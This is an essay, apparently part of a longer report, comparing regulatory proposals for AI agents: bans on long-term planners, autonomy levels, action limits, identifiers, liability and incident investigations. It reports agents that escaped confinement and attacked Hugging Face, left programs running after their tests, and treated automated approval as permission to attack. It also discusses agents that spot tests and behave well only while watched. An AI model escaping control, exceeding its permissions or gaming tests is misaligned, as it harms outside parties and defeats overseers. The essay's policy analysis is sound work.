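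perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower figures mean better prediction. Companies would have to agree on the test text and on how to count tokens, because both change the result.

Unlike a test of hacking, perplexity is available throughout training and needs no harness. But because it is calculated without a harness, it doesn't measure what an agent will be able to reach, and giving a chat model a browser and a stolen password leaves its perplexity unchanged.

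## Should agentic systems have rules of their own?

Rules based only on a model's properties don't cover the dangers that come from what the model can access, but that alone doesn't show that agents need separate rules. The right trigger for a rule depends partly on the source of the danger, and each view of AGI and language models suggests a different trigger.

| If this view is right | Rules should depend on | A typical rule |
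|---|---|---|
| Risk grows by degrees | Measured capability | Stronger safeguards for any model that passes a test of hacking skill, in a chatbot or an agent |
| Agency is the new element | Autonomy and affordances | No payments or new targets without a person's approval |
| The break comes only with AGI | Whether a planned system could escape human control | Nobody may build it until someone can show that it is safe |
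| Agents are only instruments | Who made the system and who ran it | The maker and the operator pay for the harm |

The four views correspond only loosely to the rules. Someone who thinks risk grows by degrees can still want separate rules for agents, just as European countries require a special licence for heavy lorries even though weight varies continuously. Liability is compatible with all four views, and a legislature could adopt several of these rules at once.

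### Forbidding agents that nobody can test

The strictest proposal fits the view that the risk changes in kind with AGI. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. The definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed this definition in a 2024 podcast interview with Jakub Kraus.

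The main example Cohen and his co-authors give is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. People can withhold the reward, so a sufficiently advanced agent that tries to get as much reward as possible has a reason to take control of the reward and stop anyone from interfering. The researchers think other AI agents that plan over the long term have a similar reason to deceive people and resist control.

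They also think tests are unlikely to reveal this. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that to learn whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape control, testers have to offer it one. A fake opportunity is safer, but an agent that recognises it can behave well.

Suppose an agent would misbehave at one in 20 real opportunities, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those tests. Each test then has a one in 2,000 chance of exposing it, and the agent has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row.

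Tests exposed harmful behavior in the agents of 2026. Claude Mythos 5 attacked in simulations even though it often reasoned that its victims weren't real. Cohen told Kraus that tricking agents would work for a while and then fail once an agent saw through the trick. Cohen may still prove right, but these results mean the argument for a ban depends on agents more capable than those of 2026.

The ban would also need a clear definition of which systems it covers. Cohen suggested estimating how much training computation a dangerous agent would need, and exempting systems that only imitate people, since their actions would be no more capable than a person's. He accepted that the ban would still cover some harmless systems. In 2024, he said that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners but that their strength came from imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on rewarding success,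 so the exemption has become harder to apply.

Cohen has also designed an agent that wouldn't plan over long periods. It works with a person in a sealed room and optimizes only for the reward it receives before the door opens. He said such an agent could be built but would be inconvenient for business, because it couldn't interact quickly with the outside world. The sealed room matters as well as the short assignment, because some of the July agents left programs running to help others after their own tests ended.

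### Keeping a person in control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does, rather than by how skilled the model is. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's answer. Higher up, the model chooses a tool, and higher still it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that nobody should develop systems of this kind.

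The paper assessed agents against 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, using product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research. It found that more autonomy brought both benefits and risks, but found no clear benefit from giving up human control completely. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The example shows why human checks matter, but the paper is a review and didn't measure how harm changes between levels of autonomy.

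Mitchell and her three co-authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later. The paper's proposal might not have prevented the attack. The agents wrote and ran their own code, but OpenAI had tried to confine them, so they formally counted as only semi-autonomous until they escaped. The paper also calls for ways to verify that agents can't override their limits, and such verification would have mattered more in this case than the classification.

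*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A ban on them would affect few current products if "fully autonomous" means working without any oversight, but many more if the term covers any agent that runs its own code.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability, as Morris and colleagues do, but defines its five levels by the user's role. The hospital's security test could run at any of these levels with the same model and tools.

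| User's role | What the user does | In the hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The head of security picks each server and asks the agent to suggest commands |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | She tests the mail servers while the agent tests the rest, and she can take over |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which systems matter most |
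| Approver | Resolves problems and approves important actions | The agent asks before using a password it has found |
| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | She reads the activity log |

A sensible rule for agentic systems would depend on their affordances, such as the tools they can use, as well as their autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, and another that has many tools but regularly asks for advice. The first is more autonomous, but the second could do far more damage.

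One proposal is to issue certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays within that level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Because the certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, a new tool or environment would require a renewal.

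An AI agent can perform well in one setting and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small vending-machine shop in its office, where it sold metal cubes below cost. With better models and oversight tools, the system later did much better there. But the same improved system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*, where journalists were trying to outwit it. A certificate based on its performance at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to its behaviour at the newspaper.

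A person's approval can also give little protection. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve requests without reading them, and that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated "use your best judgement" as permission to attack. Approval gives no protection against a malicious user, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, where the spies themselves approved Claude's next steps.

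### Limiting the number of actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. Thresholds for training computation miss agents that gain much of their ability from extra computation while they work. That computation is also hard to regulate, because several copies of an agent may work on one problem, or an agent may reuse results from an earlier run.

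Osogami would instead limit the number of actions an agent can take in sequence. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very little risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences had been safe. The limit could apply only to actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message, and not to steps in the agent's private reasoning.

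A long series of safe extensions can still lead to a dangerous one. An agent waiting for a good opportunity could behave well for 99 actions and misbehave on the 100th.

Cooperation causes a more immediate problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, so they averaged only about 25 actions each. The agents did many other things as well, but a limit of 50 actions per agent against outside systems might not have prevented most of the attack.

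Osogami anticipates this by counting the actions of cooperating agents together, but that works only if someone knows they are cooperating. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated from one another, so it had no reason to add up their actions. Osogami acknowledges having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

### Finding out whose agent it is

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes, among other measures, giving agents identifiers to make it easier to find out which agents are acting and on whose behalf. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, from Schneier on Security, compares a universal system of such identifiers to the IP addresses that identify computers on the internet.

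That article also describes a fictional disaster in 2028 that no test of a single agent would predict. A fault at an internet provider leads thousands of companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts in response to the extra demand. Each agent does its job, and the danger depends on how the agents interact rather than on the capability of any one model.

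An agent using a stolen password in a deliberate attack probably wouldn't show its identifier. But a server could refuse requests that lacked one, and the developer could keep records of what its agents sent out. Such records might have helped in July. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

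### Who should answer for an agent?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on economics and agency law, which governs people who act for others. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises three problems he takes from these fields. The person who delegates a job knows less about the work than the agent does, has to leave some decisions to it, and can't be sure of its loyalty. All three arise for the head of security, who can't read every command and has to trust the agent to put the hospital's interests ahead of its own test score.

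Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the rules on scope of authority and on delegation to subagents are especially relevant. If the hospital's agent asks another company's agent to scan a server, a court could ask whether the hospital had authorised it to bring in help. But the comparison with human agents is limited, because a human who exceeds their authority can lose their job or their savings. An AI agent has neither, so the threat of a penalty has to influence the people behind it.

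People who regard agents as instruments would put all the duties on the people behind them, but many companies may be involved. One may train the model, another build the agent and a third connect it to its customers' accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands". They argue that the EU AI Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and separate roles for each company, none of which fits agents well. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, if a company links systems from several providers using tools of its own choice, no one counts as the provider of the whole chain under the Act, and no one has to assess the combination.

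The last company in the supply chain may not know enough to prevent harm, although making it responsible would be simple. Reed, Austria and colleagues examine four regulatory systems, including UK financial services, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). They conclude that much of the necessary knowledge and control lies with suppliers, so regulation should reach them too. They also think supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk because it comes too late.

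*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that banking guidance issued by three US federal agencies in April excludes generative and agentic AI. Each bank remains responsible for governing these systems without further instructions from the regulators.

### Learning from incidents

METR wants developers to keep a record of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, its Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Four leading developers contributed models and private information to that report.

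METR wants investigators to have enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. The aim is to find out what motivated the agents, how training produced that motive, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

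The investigation of the July attack fell well short of this, partly because it depended on the access OpenAI agreed to. A law could give investigators a right to access, as laws in many countries already do after air accidents. Such a law would help prevent a second incident but not the first, so it is a poor substitute for safeguards where one failure could be irreversible.

### Can a law define an agent?

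One objection to separate rules is that a model can become an agent after it leaves its developer, as GPT-4 did with Auto-GPT. A rule that applied only to developers would not cover this, but lawmakers could apply it to whoever connects the tools. A hospital that gave a chatbot access to its servers would then need a new assessment, just as a certificate under Feng's scheme would lapse after such a change. This approach would work much less well for a private person who downloads a model and runs it at home.

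An agent's powers can grow too gradually for anyone to notice. *Deontic Policies* describes agents in financial companies that begin by giving advice, after which the companies gradually relax the requirement for confirmation and raise the agents' limits. Eventually an agent has the powers of a high-risk system but still works under the rules for a cautious trial. The paper quotes another source's description of this: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". A fixed trigger, such as the first payment without approval, would at least force someone to decide.

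Such a trigger can be useful even if, as critics can object, it is partly arbitrary and companies will design products to stay just below it. Speed limits have both defects and are still useful. Some thresholds also mark a real change in what people have to do. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The software at level 3 may be only slightly better, but in certain conditions the car does all the driving, including monitoring the road, and the driver has to be ready to take over.

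*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as evidence that a graded scale can support both regulation and industry practice. The nearest equivalent for agents is the difference between a person who approves an important action beforehand and one who reads about it afterwards. The person who approves the action can prevent a mistake, as the driver can at level 2, but the one who reads about it later cannot.

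Unlike a car, an agent can do many kinds of tasks and quickly gain new tools. Its official level may also be a poor predictor of what it will do, as the July attack showed.

Rules for agents also don't cover harmful advice. Osogami lists producing a document among the actions that are acceptable on their own, but a document could explain how to make a dangerous virus. This is a strong reason not to rely on agent rules alone. It is only a weak reason to reject them, because Osogami doesn't propose abolishing other controls and regards training computation as one part of a wider set of rules.

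### What each policy would catch

Two cases show how the policies differ. In the first, a developer is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills when the agent attacks an outside company that nobody had named as a target. In the second, a malicious person asks a released model for help with a biological weapon. The model has no tools and only answers questions.

| Policy | Agent under internal test | Chat-only model |
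|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Catch it if they apply before release and require secure testing | Catch it if tests measure biological knowledge |
| Limits on autonomy and access | Catch it if they cover internal tests and the isolation works | Miss it |
| Ban on advanced long-term planners | Misses agents like those of 2026, and would stop later ones before any test | Misses it unless the model also qualifies as a planner |
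| Identifiers and activity records | Help to trace the attack | Add little, since the person acts |
| Liability for makers and operators | Pays the victim and encourages care | May encourage care, but can't cover a catastrophe |
| Independent investigation | Helps to prevent a repeat | Misses it if it covers only agents that defy their users |

Only capability thresholds could prevent both kinds of harm in 2026, and they work differently for each. If tests show that the chat-only model knows enough to help make a weapon, the developer can filter its answers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. For the agent under test, a high score shows only that an escape would be serious. Preventing the escape depends on the network around the agent, which a test of the model doesn't examine.

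A certificate or capability threshold that applied only at release would have come too late for Hugging Face, as would most duties in the EU AI Act. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers might justify giving an agent full autonomy in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. That is reasonable if the environment really is closed, so a regulator would need evidence that somebody had tried to break out of it.

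Liability suits the first case fairly well. A single company built the agent, ran it and designed the test, so a court wouldn't have to divide the blame among several parties. Assigning blame would be harder in a case like the one at AISI, where Anthropic made the model but AISI set up the exercise and switched off the filters.

In the second case the harm could be far larger than any company could pay for. Suppose a model or agent creates a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to lose only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. It would save money by refusing a $100 million safeguard that removed the danger. Liability therefore works best for harms that a company could pay for and survive, and a regulator would have to require safeguards against the rest.

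The two cases support a fairly narrow set of extra rules for agents. Whoever connects a capable model to tools, even for an internal test, would have to limit what the model can reach, keep records that the model can't alter, and have someone else try to break the limits. The rules could become stricter as the model's skills and access grow. An agent that books tennis courts would need little more than a restriction to one website and a spending limit equal to the price of a court.
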